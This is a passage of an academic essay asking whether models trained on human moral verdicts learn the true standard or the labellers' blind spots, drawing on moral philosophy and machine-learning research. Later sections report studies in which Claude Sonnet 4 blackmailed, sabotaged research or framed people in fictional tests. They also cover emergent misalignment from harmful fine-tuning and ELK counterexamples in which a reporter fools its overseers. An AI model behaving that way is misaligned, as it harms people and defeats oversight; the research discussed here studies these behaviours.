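Moral particularists deny that any set of principles captures morality, and many of them appeal to shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue against them. They start from the way that non-moral information changes people's verdicts. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. They learn that breaking the promise saved a life and judge it right, then learn that it also cost many more lives and return to their first verdict. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the argument that Jackson and colleagues build on our ability to make such judgments:

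1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples.
2. After enough examples, they can apply the word correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation of this ability is that the cases have something in common, which people have latched onto.
4. Therefore, the cases to which a moral word applies share a non-moral pattern.

The pattern may be complicated, and it may be disjunctive, meaning that it consists of alternatives joined by "or". Suppose an act were wrong if it harmed someone without consent or deceived someone without benefiting others. This rule would make 14 of the 32 cases wrong, and all 14 would have in common only that each meets at least one of the two conditions. Tsu grants that such a pattern is not trivial. By contrast, a list of the 14 cases joined by "or" would be trivial, since anyone can write such a list for any set of cases, and it can't be used to judge a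 case that is not on it.

Tsu objects mainly to premise 3. One objection, from Jay Garfield, is that people have limited minds, so a pattern they could learn would have to be short and clear, but then it is puzzling that nobody has stated it. This is not a strong objection, because people learn some non-moral words from examples even though nobody can define them. Väyrynen points out that nobody can define "horse" or "red" without using those words or close relatives of them, and the same seems true of "painful" and of some terms for biological structures.

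Tsu's other objections offer rival explanations of how people apply words to new cases. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn the features of typical members of a category, since they take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. John Horty's theory is that people learn defaults, such as "birds fly", along with the conditions that defeat them. Neither account requires all birds to share a feature.

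Both accounts are damaging if a pattern has to be a common feature, but a learner doesn't need one. It could store a few typical wrong acts and classify a new act as wrong if it is similar enough to one of them, or it could store a set of defaults and exceptions. In each case, the learner uses a finite rule to get from non-moral features to a verdict. Such a rule might not satisfy a philosopher looking for moral principles, but it would be enough for a network to compute M.

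The rival explanation that Tsu takes from McDowell locates the pattern in people. We group certain acts together because we share interests, feelings and a sense of what is outrageous, and the acts need not resemble each other in any other way. Tsu's example is a grown man who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as filial piety, while someone from elsewhere could watch it many times without understanding why. If all moral words worked like this, a learner would have to model the people who use them. It could then extend those people's verdicts to new cases, which would make it a good predictor of H. Whether it also computed M would depend on how far their shared reactions could be wrong.

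Premise 2 matters even more for the choice between M and H. It assumes that people apply moral words correctly to new cases. In a footnote, Tsu mentions doubts about this, citing experiments that might show that people are bad at using their own moral concepts. Tsu sets these doubts aside because both parties to the dispute accept that people are competent. The evaluators in the five-feature world are not fully competent. They have learned to give consistent verdicts on new cases, including cases with unfamiliar victims, and four of these verdicts are wrong. Their consistency on new cases is evidence that H has a pattern, but it is evidence of a pattern in M only to the extent that their verdicts are correct.

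Jackson and colleagues have a second argument, which does not rely on learning. They take it as a platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are, so someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide has to point to a relevant difference between the two. If wrong acts had nothing in common in non-moral terms, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply the same word to all of them and to nothing else. Tsu replies that people apply one word, "jade", to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions. He adds that the platitude is empty until someone specifies a measure of similarity, since the two minerals are alike by some measures and unlike by others.

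Tsu's second reply brings back Goodman's problem, because someone who classifies things by grueness will count all grue emeralds as similar. The platitude then requires only that two acts alike in every non-moral respect receive the same verdict. This guarantees that M is a function of the non-moral facts, but not that anyone could learn M from examples, since an arbitrary list of verdicts would meet the same requirement.

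Well before language models, Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify moral situations without principles. Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) by training simple recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time, to classify moral cases. Guarini used the results to question whether such networks support Dancy's position, and proposed an alternative that gives a role to contributory standards. These standards specify how a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict alone, and they are short and simple enough for people to survey. A network may respond to features in a way that such standards describe even if nobody has programmed it with principles. But Guarini's networks were small and covered only a few cases, so they can't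 show whether morality as a whole has a pattern.

### "Worse by a disjunction"

If there are patterns in people's moral verdicts, there are many of them, and something has to determine which one the word "wrong" refers to. McGinn's *Morality and the Skeptical Paradox* raises Kripke's problem for the rule that people should keep their promises. Someone who forgets a promise has broken this rule and has not thereby followed a different one that lets forgetful people break their promises, but behaviour alone does not distinguish the two descriptions.

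According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis's answer to quus was that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them resemble each other more. On his view, a word refers to the most natural property that fits how people use it. Adding large numbers is the same kind of thing as adding small ones, but quadding large numbers is different from quadding small ones, so quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". Addition is therefore a better candidate for what people mean by "plus", and green is a better candidate than grue for what they mean by "green".

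Lewis needed natural properties for other purposes too, including his theory of laws of nature, so he did not invent them just to answer Kripke. The encyclopedia lists four objections to using them in this way:

- Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that applies both to properties that figure in laws and to mathematical functions such as addition.
- Naturalness might determine which answers are correct without explaining why a speaker ought to give them.
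- People know what they mean by "plus" without working out which function is most natural, and they normally have authority about it.
- The theory seems to leave speakers no part in choosing what they mean, because the structure of the world chooses for them.

The last three objections matter less for a trained model than for a person, because few people think that a network has authority about what its outputs mean, or that it chose their meaning. The first objection still applies, because anyone who applies the theory to M and H needs a way to compare how natural moral functions are.

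James Shaw's version replaces Lewis's technical notion with the everyday ideas of regularity and uniformity. On Shaw's view, a person means addition by "plus" because addition is the most regular and uniform way to continue the answers they have clearly got right. The *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) contains two objections to this reply. Alexander Miller returns to the puzzle of how people can know without inference what they mean when their later behaviour can prove them wrong. Miller argues that if judgments about regularity share both features, Shaw has moved the puzzle without solving it, and that if they do not, it is unclear how meaning could consist in regularity. Shaw thinks a reply to the sceptic does not have to explain how people know what they mean. Miller finds this hard to reconcile with Shaw's complaint that Lewis's theory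 is remote from how people ordinarily think about meaning.

Oskari Kuusela's objection is more relevant to moral learning. Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to add 2 but after 1000 writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Kuusela argues that what counts as the same depends on the rule, so sameness cannot determine which rule someone is following.

In the five-feature world, Shaw's test seems to favour M. Someone who has condemned harm without consent in every familiar case, and then excuses it when the victim is a stranger, appears to have started doing something different. But the evaluators see strangers as a different kind of case, so they would say that condemning harm to a stranger is the change, just as the pupil thinks writing 1002 would be. Shaw can reply that they are mistaken about what is uniform, but then Shaw needs a standard of uniformity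 other than people's own sense of it, which brings the view closer to Lewis's.

Lewis's test also gives M a narrow advantage. H differs from M by a conjunction rather than a disjunction, since it also requires that the victim be familiar. An added requirement does not always make a property strange, as being green and square is not grue-like. But Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of the properties of fundamental physics. Harm and consent would need enormously long definitions, and adding familiarity would make H's longer still.

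As with a preference for functions of few features, H gains the advantage if the correct standard contains exceptions that the evaluators overlook, such as permission to lie to protect someone from violence. A rule that assigned "wrong" to the most natural property close to people's use might then pick H. Shapelessness adds a further difficulty, because if wrongness has no non-moral pattern, it has no short definition in physical terms. Someone who accepts both shapelessness and Lewis's theory would have to count wrongness as natural in its own right, without deriving its naturalness from physics.

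### Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers have used natural properties in this way to answer a problem about moral words. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed the problem in papers from the early 1990s, adapting a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a substance other than H₂O. People there also call it "water", but their word refers to that substance, so a visitor from Earth who says that water is H₂O does not disagree with them.

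Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" to assess and guide conduct, as people on Earth do. On Earth, suppose, people's use of these words ultimately responds to the consequences of acts. On Moral Twin Earth, where people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, it responds to whether acts break certain duties. Some moral realists had claimed that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. Horgan and Timmons object:

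1. If this theory is correct, "wrong" refers to one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. In that case, when someone from Earth calls an act wrong and someone from Moral Twin Earth calls it not wrong, they do not disagree, because both can be right.
3. But they do disagree.
4. Therefore, the theory is incorrect.

In the five-feature world, the evaluators' use of "wrong" depends on harm, lack of consent and familiarity. If the word referred to whatever regulates their use of it, it would refer to the property that H picks out rather than the one that M picks out. Their verdicts on strangers would then be true, and a stranger who protested would be talking about a different property. A theory that implies the evaluators can't have a blind spot about strangers is incomplete.

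Lewis's theory allows a word to refer to a property that does not match its use exactly, if the property is natural enough to make up for the poor fit. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. In 2006, Mark van Roojen applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth. Both communities could refer to the same moral property, despite using moral words differently, if that property were more natural than its rivals. He suggested that the relevant standard of naturalness may vary with the subject, so a property could be natural for ethics without being natural for physics. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended a related solution in 2016. They argued that a realist can treat some moral property as elite, their term for natural in Lewis's sense, and so explain why people with very different moral practices can still disagree.

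Geoffrey Sayre-McCord reaches a similar result in *Good on Twin Earth* (1997). He suggests that moral words refer to moral kinds, much as "water" refers to a natural kind, but that moral theory rather than science identifies these moral kinds. The best moral theory would then determine what "wrong" applies to, even when people who haven't discovered that theory use the word.

These views explain how the evaluators could mean M by "wrong" while giving the verdicts of H, but they rely on the large assumption that one moral property is much more natural than its rivals. If the property that matters on Earth and the one that matters on Moral Twin Earth are about equally natural, each community will refer to its own and the disagreement will disappear again. Sayre-McCord's version has to assume that moral theory would settle on the same kinds whichever community developed it. It is also unclear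 why naturalness should have any moral authority. If someone proved that the most natural property near our use of "wrong" did not cover cruelty to animals, few people would take this as a reason to stop objecting to it.

### What a model's words mean and what it computes

Even a complete theory of reference would not show which function a network has learned. If a thermometer reads three degrees too high, its "20" still refers to 20 degrees Celsius because of how people use such numbers. The reading is false because "20" has that ordinary meaning.

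A language model's "wrong" may get its meaning from human usage in the same way. Putnam pointed out that he could use "elm" to refer to elms, although he could not tell them from beeches, because other speakers could. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can inherit reference like this. If it can, and humans refer to M when they say "wrong", then a model that computes H makes four false statements about unfamiliar victims. If the model's "wrong" instead means only "disapproved of by the evaluators", it still computes H and gives the same verdicts, but those four statements are true and are not about morality.

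The converse is possible too. Suppose a network outputs 1 for harm without consent and 0 for everything else. Neither number has a moral meaning until someone reads 1 as "wrong", and the network then computes M. So we could use a theory that fixes the reference of "wrong" to decide whether to call a model's verdicts mistaken, but the tracking and mirror hypotheses are about which verdicts the model gives.

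The fact that a natural property attracts reference doesn't show that training will lead a network to learn it. Lewis's principle constrains how we interpret someone's words, while training adjusts weights to reduce error. Whether training favours functions that are natural in Lewis's sense has to be established by studying networks.

### Whether the best judges detect or determine

So far M has been a standard that the evaluators could fail to meet. But some accounts of moral truth define correct verdicts as those people would reach in suitable conditions. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Philosophers ask a similar question about any subject on which some judges are better than others, namely whether the best judges detect the truth or their verdicts determine it.

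Shape and colour illustrate the contrast. A coin would be round even if every careful observer thought otherwise. It is much more plausible that being red consists partly in looking red to normal observers in good light. According to Croom, Mark Johnston calls concepts like red "response-dependent" because they depend on concepts of our own responses. McDowell thought moral concepts are like this in some respects, but he did not conclude that moral properties are unreal.

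Ideal-judge views apply the idea to ethics. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines everyone's situation, has no special interests or passions at stake, and is consistent. On this view, M is an evaluators' function whose evaluators are ideal. A model that tracks M mirrors those evaluators, so choosing between tracking and mirroring means choosing whether to mirror ideal evaluators or actual ones.

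Whether M and H still differ depends on how the view idealizes the judges. The evaluators in the five-feature world already know every relevant fact about each case, so more information would not change their verdicts on strangers. Consistency might not change them either, because they treat all strangers alike and regard familiarity as a relevant difference. If the ideal judges were these evaluators with perfect information and consistency, they would still judge the four disputed cases "not wrong". M would then be identical to H, and the verdicts that seemed to show a blind spot would be morally correct. If the ideal judges also had to imagine each victim's situation vividly and give it equal weight, they would presumably condemn the harm.

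The choice of idealization therefore needs to be justified. Crispin Wright proposed a test for whether the best judges determine the truth about a subject. We must be able to describe the ideal conditions for judging without presupposing truths of the kind in question, and the description must be more substantive than "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Colour comes close to passing, since people can describe normal eyesight and daylight without first settling which things are red. Wright thought morality fails, because deciding who is a suitable moral judge already takes moral judgment. The dispute over strangers supports him. People who think strangers' interests matter equally will say an ideal judge is impartial, while the evaluators may say an ideal judge is loyal.

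Ideal judges also don't solve the developer's original practical problem, because they do not exist and cannot supply labels. A developer can bring the real evaluators closer to the ideal by giving them more time, more information or a wider range of colleagues. Each change replaces H with another function, H′, that may be closer to M. But a model trained on the new labels could still reproduce the improved evaluators' remaining errors. There may also be more than one M, if two groups who start with different attitudes would still disagree after the same idealization.

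### Relativism, expressivism and error theory

A relativist says that an act is wrong relative to the standards of some community. People can misapply their own standards, so M and H can differ even when the evaluators are the whole community. Whether M and H differ about strangers depends on the evaluators' standards. If the evaluators accept a general rule against harming people without consent but fail to notice that it covers strangers, then harming a stranger is wrong relative to their standards, and H misclassifies it. If their rule protects only familiar people, M and H are the same function relative to their standards, but not relative to the strangers' standards. A relativist who asks whether a model has learned M therefore has to specify whose standards define M.

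Expressivists, today's main non-cognitivists, hold that someone who calls an act wrong expresses disapproval of it, or a plan not to do such things, so their account does not start from moral truth. A. J. Ayer's early version implied that moral statements are neither true nor false and that genuine moral disagreement is impossible. If so, M would have no correct verdicts to return, and a model could at best reproduce someone's attitudes. Later expressivists, including Blackburn and Gibbard, try to make sense of moral truth and error within expressivism. They can say that the evaluators would call harm to strangers permissible and that it is still wrong. The first part describes the evaluators and the second expresses disapproval of the harm, so M and H remain distinct.

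On this later view, calling a model a tracker both describes its verdicts and endorses them. Whether the model returns "wrong" in all four disputed cases is an ordinary fact about it, but deciding whether "wrong" is the right verdict in those cases means taking a moral stand. Two people could therefore agree on everything about how a model behaves and still disagree about whether it tracks M.

Expressivists about morality explain moral words through the attitudes or plans they express, and this requires facts about which actions accord with a plan. If they also deny that there are facts about what accords with what, they can no longer give this explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an objection to expressivism about meaning. It also applies to an expressivist who extends the view to the model's rule and says that there is no fact about which function the model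 follows.

Error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended in 1977, is the hardest view to combine with M. According to Mackie, people who make moral claims are trying to describe moral features of the world, but there are no such features, so every claim that an act is wrong is false. If "not wrong" is just the denial of "wrong", M returns "not wrong" in all 32 cases. The evaluators then mislabeled the four familiar cases of harm without consent, and their verdicts on strangers, which looked like the blind spot, are correct. A model that matched the training labels could not be a tracker, because M does not fit those labels. If "not wrong" instead means "permissible", it is also a moral claim, so neither verdict is correct in any case and M returns nothing.

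No developer would want a tracker of that kind, and Mackie did not want people to give up moral judgment. He thought that accepting some moral judgments helps people cooperate when their sympathies are too limited to make them do so. An error theorist can therefore replace M with the function that returns whichever verdicts would best support cooperation if people accepted them. The evaluators can also be wrong about which verdicts those are. If they trade with strangers or live beside them, excusing harm to strangers may undermine cooperation that the evaluators rely on. A model could then learn either the verdicts that would support cooperation or the verdicts that the evaluators would give.

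## Inductive bias: which function training favours

In the five-feature world, 65,536 functions fit the labels, but each training run ends with weights that compute just one of them. The labels don't determine which one, so it must depend on the rest of the training process, including the network's design, its random starting weights, the way the training program changes them, and any penalty the developer adds.

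In one simple case, a network receives each of the five features as a 0 or a 1, and the familiarity input is 1 for an unfamiliar victim. Every training case has a familiar victim, so this input is always 0 during training. The training program corrects errors by changing the weights attached to each input in proportion to that input, so it never changes the familiarity weights in response to an error. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Over a long run, this reduces the familiarity weights to almost nothing, and the trained network ignores familiarity. If it fits all 16 labels, it gives the same verdicts for unfamiliar victims as for familiar ones, so it computes M.

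This result depends on how the developer codes the features. If 1 stands for a familiar victim, the input is always 1 in training and the network can use it as a constant. Changing the input to 0 removes that constant, and the effect depends on how much the network relied on it. A language model has no separate input for familiarity. It receives words such as "stranger", and training on text prediction has already adjusted many of the weights that process them. Finding out which functions real networks favour therefore requires experiments.

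### The preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that classify combinations of seven yes/no features. There are 2^7 = 128 inputs and 2^128 possible functions. Earlier work had set the weights of such networks at random, without any training, and found that the probability of computing a function f falls exponentially as f becomes more complex:

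P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K̃(f) is an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute the true value for every function, so researchers write a function's outputs as a string and measure how far a standard method can compress it.

A bias towards simple functions has to be very strong to have much effect, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by changing the spread of the random weights. With a narrow spread, the bias roughly cancelled the growth in numbers, so a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With a wide spread, the network nearly always computed a complex function because complex functions are so numerous, even though each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function.

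Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted all 64 labels, starting from 1,000 different sets of random weights. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those labels. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes on the other 64 inputs. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. This is good evidence that the bias is a cause of successful generalization, because the experiment changed the bias while keeping the labels the same. It also shows that training favours some of the functions that fit over others, contrary to what the proof about correct feedback assumed.

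The same bias can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one, even though every label was correct.

Whether this finding favours M or H depends on which kind of simplicity matters. In the five-feature world, M depends on two conditions and H on three, so counting conditions favours M. But *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) found that very simple networks with random weights tend to give most inputs the same output. That bias favours H, which classes 4 of the 32 cases as wrong, while M classes 8 as wrong. The size principle also favoured H, but on the basis of how likely the examples are under each hypothesis.

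Compressing the list of outputs doesn't settle whether H or M is simpler, because the result depends on the order of the cases. Suppose we number the cases in binary, with one digit for each feature. If familiarity is the first digit, H's list contains one block of four "wrong" verdicts and M's contains two, so H looks simpler. If familiarity is the last digit, M's list has one block of eight "wrong" verdicts, while H's alternates between "wrong" and "not wrong" over the same stretch, so M looks simpler. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) criticises vague measures more generally.

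According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, researchers have no precise way to compare the biases of different network designs except to test them, and choosing a design for a given dataset is still largely trial and error.

### Musat's theorem

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a theorem connecting weight decay with Kolmogorov complexity for looped transformers with constant precision. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. A looped transformer applies the same block of computation repeatedly while its working memory grows, so with suitable weights it can run any computer program. Constant precision means that every weight is a multiple of a fixed small number δ, up to a fixed maximum size.

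The theorem is about the weight norm, ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 it is the sum of their squares, which ordinary weight decay keeps small. For a function f, the smallest norm of any such network that computes f satisfies

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f), as K(f) → ∞,

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If the shortest program for f is 2^20 bits long (about a million), the right-hand side is 2^20/20, or about 52,000. If the approximation were exact, a network with about 52,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size could compute f.

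The proof has two parts:

1. Any network can be turned into a program that lists its non-zero weights. If the left-hand side is n, there are at most n of them, because each contributes at least 1. Giving the position of each takes about log₂ n bits, so the program has about n log₂ n bits. The shortest program for f cannot be longer than that.
2. Any program can be stored in a network as a pattern of zero and non-zero weights. Because a non-zero weight could be in many different places, its position carries information, and a program of L bits needs only about L/log₂ L non-zero weights. A comparatively small circuit then reads the program and runs it.

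Musat also proves that, with the right strength of weight decay, the weights that best balance training error against the norm come close to the shortest possible description of the data, again in the limit. Such a preference for simplicity can lead a learner to treat a few of the evaluators' mistakes as noise, but not to ignore a mistake they make often. Suppose M's program is 50 bits shorter than H's, and the description allows for one wrong label in 1,000. Each label that M fails to match adds about 10 bits to the description that uses M. That description is shorter than H's by a fraction of a bit if there are five such labels, but longer if there are six.

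The theorem has three limits that matter for the choice between M and H. The first is that it concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find. Musat doesn't analyse training, but shows that choosing the weights of a very large looped network independently at random produces either a large norm or, almost always, a network that never outputs anything.

The theorem is also asymptotic. M and H probably share most of their content, so their complexities may be close. If K(M) were 1,000,000 bits and K(H) were 1,000,100, they would differ by 0.01%, and the theorem doesn't specify how complex a function must be for the approximation to be that accurate. We therefore can't use it to determine which of the two needs the smaller norm. It is even less informative in the five-feature world, because a short program can list all 32 verdicts.

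Finally, K(f) depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every function's complexity by at most a fixed amount, which makes no difference in the limit but can change which of two given functions is simpler. This dependence, which Musat acknowledges, leaves Goodman's symmetry problem unsolved.

### A moral standard with an overlooked complication

A biased version of the truth can be simpler than the truth itself. In the original example the truth is simpler, but a small change reverses the order. In the changed example, the fifth feature is whether the victim depends wholly on the agent's word, like a patient who has no way to check what a doctor says. No training case has this feature. M condemns both harm without consent and deceiving someone who depends wholly on the agent's word. The evaluators overlook this kind of deception, so H condemns only harm without consent.

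| | Original example | Changed example |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth feature | victim is familiar | victim depends wholly on the agent's word |
| Value in training | always yes | always no |
| Conditions in M | 2 | 4 |
| Conditions in H | 3 | 2 |
| Unlabelled cases where M and H differ | 4 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

Of the 16 cases with a dependent victim, 8 involve deception. Two of those 8 also involve harm without consent, which both functions class as wrong, so M and H differ on the other 6. Every label is correct, as before, but counting conditions now favours H. The bias towards giving most inputs the same output also favours H, since H classes 8 of the 32 cases as wrong and M classes 14. The simple network described earlier would also compute H if the developer coded dependence as 1, because it would learn to ignore an input that was always 0 in training. The same process led it to M in the original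 example.

Actual morality probably resembles both examples in places. Some moral progress has consisted of removing an exception, as when people began applying to outsiders a rule they already applied to each other. But doctors, trustees and parents have special duties that a short general rule would miss. If shapelessness is true, M may have no short description in non-moral terms.

H may not be simple either. Evaluators' verdicts vary with their mood, their tiredness and the wording of the question, and a program that reproduced all this variation would be very long. A learner that favours simple functions is more likely to learn a simpler version of H that leaves out the random variation but keeps the systematic blind spots.

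*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. It argues that such a solution probably relies on superficial features, even when it does well on held-out data, and proposes using a small network to detect whether a dataset allows such a solution. This test would give a useful warning in the changed example, where a small network could fit every label by computing H, but a false one in the original example, where it could do so by computing M. The method therefore helps only if the developer already has some reason to think the correct standard is complicated.

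Requiring a symmetry also reduces the number of candidates. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions on lists for which removing or replacing items has the same effect before or after applying the function. Under this requirement, one example, turning [2, 3] into [3, 2], is enough to determine that the function reverses lists of every length.

Impartiality could play the same role in ethics. If the verdict must not depend on the fifth feature, exactly one function fits the 16 labels. That function is M in the original example and H in the changed one. A symmetry can therefore remove the underdetermination completely, but choosing the right symmetry requires knowing which differences between cases matter morally.

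### What a pretrained model already contains

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict a vast amount of human writing before they train it on people's verdicts. Pretraining can change which functions are simple for the model. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which for a pretrained model includes its weights. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it to someone who owns a copy. Similarly, a function with a long program may need only a short addition to a model that already computes most of it.

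There is a good argument that this favours H. To predict what people write, a model has to predict what they will praise and condemn. It has probably learned to do this fairly well before it sees the evaluators' labels, so learning H may require little more than connecting an existing computation to the output. Pretraining gives M no such direct advantage, because it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

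However, people also write about moral mistakes, including their own, and argue with each other. A model that can predict a careful critic of the evaluators must be able to take account of considerations the evaluators miss. Predicting what such a critic would say may add no more complexity than predicting what the evaluators would say. Human opinion in general also differs from H. In the changed example, if many writers condemn doctors who deceive their patients, the opinion the model has learned to predict may be closer to M than to the evaluators' verdicts. So the argument supports the idea that a pretrained model will reproduce somebody's judgements, but not necessarily those of the people who labelled its cases.

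A similar dispute about simplicity arises in the work on latent knowledge. The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues describe has to convert the predictor's variables into the ones people use, and its description may get longer as the predictor grows larger and less like a human mind. The human simulator needs only a model of how people reason, and the length of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. This is a reason to expect simplicity to favour the human simulator.

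A penalty on computation, however, might favour the direct translator if the training questions were hard enough. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, and the direct translator can reuse that work, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the footage again. Christiano and colleagues thought this more promising than their earlier ideas but could not show that it would work. Simulating a person might still take less computation than translating from a very large predictor.

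The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, along with a counterexample to each main type:

- Some people proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, and picking one of the possible events that fit the footage.
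- Others proposed penalizing a reporter if its workings helped another model predict people. A human simulator with scrambled workings would avoid the penalty.
- A third idea was to require that small changes in the predictor's internal state produce small changes in the answers. But a predictor might store facts as sentences, and adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly while reversing what it says about the world.

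The first two counterexamples show that the proposals could fail if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, but they are not evidence that it is. The third proposal would have a further problem in ethics, where one fact can reverse a verdict. In the changed example, M's verdict on a harmless deception depends entirely on whether the victim can check what the agent says. A penalty on abrupt changes could therefore count against M.

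The argument from speed is also weaker for moral questions. A model may be able to predict people's verdicts without representing wrongness, so a tracker might have no finished answer to reuse. The tracker could still reuse the model's representations of harm, consent and deception, but so could a model that computes H.

### The same verdicts with different reasons

Experiments on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples) show that identical verdicts can teach a model different things. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, using fictional situations in which an AI system could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time.

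Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, in which the AI system always behaved acceptably, reduced the rate of unacceptable behaviour only to 15%. The researchers then produced new transcripts by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about its values, and deleted that instruction before training. The AI system still behaved acceptably in every transcript, but it more often explained why. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. The actions were acceptable in both sets, so the difference must come from other features of the text, most plausibly the added reasoning.

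In a third set of transcripts, the AI system advised users on their ethical dilemmas and faced no such temptations itself. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, and the rate fell to about 1%. The rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader test of misaligned behaviour.

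Reasons can reduce underdetermination because they mention features of a case. Suppose an evaluator in the original example writes that an act was wrong "because she was hurt and had not agreed to it". This reason applies equally to strangers, so a learner trained on it has some evidence for M that the bare label doesn't give. But the evaluators in the changed example overlook the importance of a victim's dependence on the agent's word, so they would never mention it, and their reasons would favour H.

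For the same reason, these results do not show that Claude tracks M. Anthropic's statement of values guided the training answers, and the tests mostly covered behaviour that nearly everyone condemns. A model that had learned what Anthropic would approve of should therefore improve just as much as one that had learned M. The two hypotheses predict different answers only in cases that Anthropic would misjudge.

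The work also includes a real counterpart to the familiarity feature. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that with another name, the model relied less on the character it learned in safety training and more on how AI systems behave in the stories in its training data. So some of what it learned seems to be about how Claude behaves, rather than how any AI system should behave.

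More varied training data can discourage such conditions. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to training conversations that did not need them, and varied the instructions before each conversation. The model then improved slightly faster on the tests of blackmail and sabotage. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a similar finding by Kawata and colleagues about small-scale pattern learning. A transformer trained on varied data learned to find an item by its content, which also worked on new kinds of input, whereas training on less varied data taught it to rely on the item's position, which did not work on them. Variation helps because it rules out functions that depend on the varied feature. In the original example, however, adding cases with unfamiliar victims would not help if the same evaluators labelled them.

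### Narrow and broad lessons from harmful data

Research on emergent misalignment has found that a model fine-tuned on harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice, often begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The medical training data fit both a function that gives bad advice only about medicine and one that gives bad advice about everything, and models often learn something closer to the broader function.

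*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time, on one model and one kind of harmful data. None improved the model's behaviour on other subjects without fitting the training data less well. The preference for the broad lesson is therefore not specific to one schedule, although other models or training methods might still favour the narrow one.

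*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) suggests a mechanism that could help to explain this. It concerns models that process both images and text, and splits a model's internal state for an input x into two parts:

h(x) = μ + ν(x),

where μ is the same for every input and ν(x) varies. If all the answers in the fine-tuning data use a limited vocabulary, moving μ towards that vocabulary reduces the error on every example at once. Training therefore keeps pushing μ in the same direction. A model could avoid this change on other subjects by making it depend on x, but the fine-tuning data contain no other subjects and so do not reward it for doing so. The paper offers this derivation as motivation for its experiments, and it does not establish that harmful advice spreads in the same way.

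Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuning a model on harmful data affects its answers to some prompts more than others. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset on 822 prompts, and measured how far each prompt's internal representation in the original model was from the average representation of the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Changing only the format of the training examples, such as from requests for advice to computer code, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. An automated judge scored the answers for harmfulness, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60), so the exact figures are less secure than the overall pattern.

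If moral lessons spread in the same way, a model's verdicts on unfamiliar victims will depend partly on how similar its representations of strangers and familiar people were before fine-tuning. The lesson about harm without consent should extend to strangers, as M requires, if those representations were very similar, but it may not if they were very different, even though M has fewer conditions. In the changed example, similar representations of dependent and independent victims would favour H instead. Li and colleagues studied harmful behaviour in general, so this prediction about moral verdicts still needs testing.

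### Kripke's objection to simplicity

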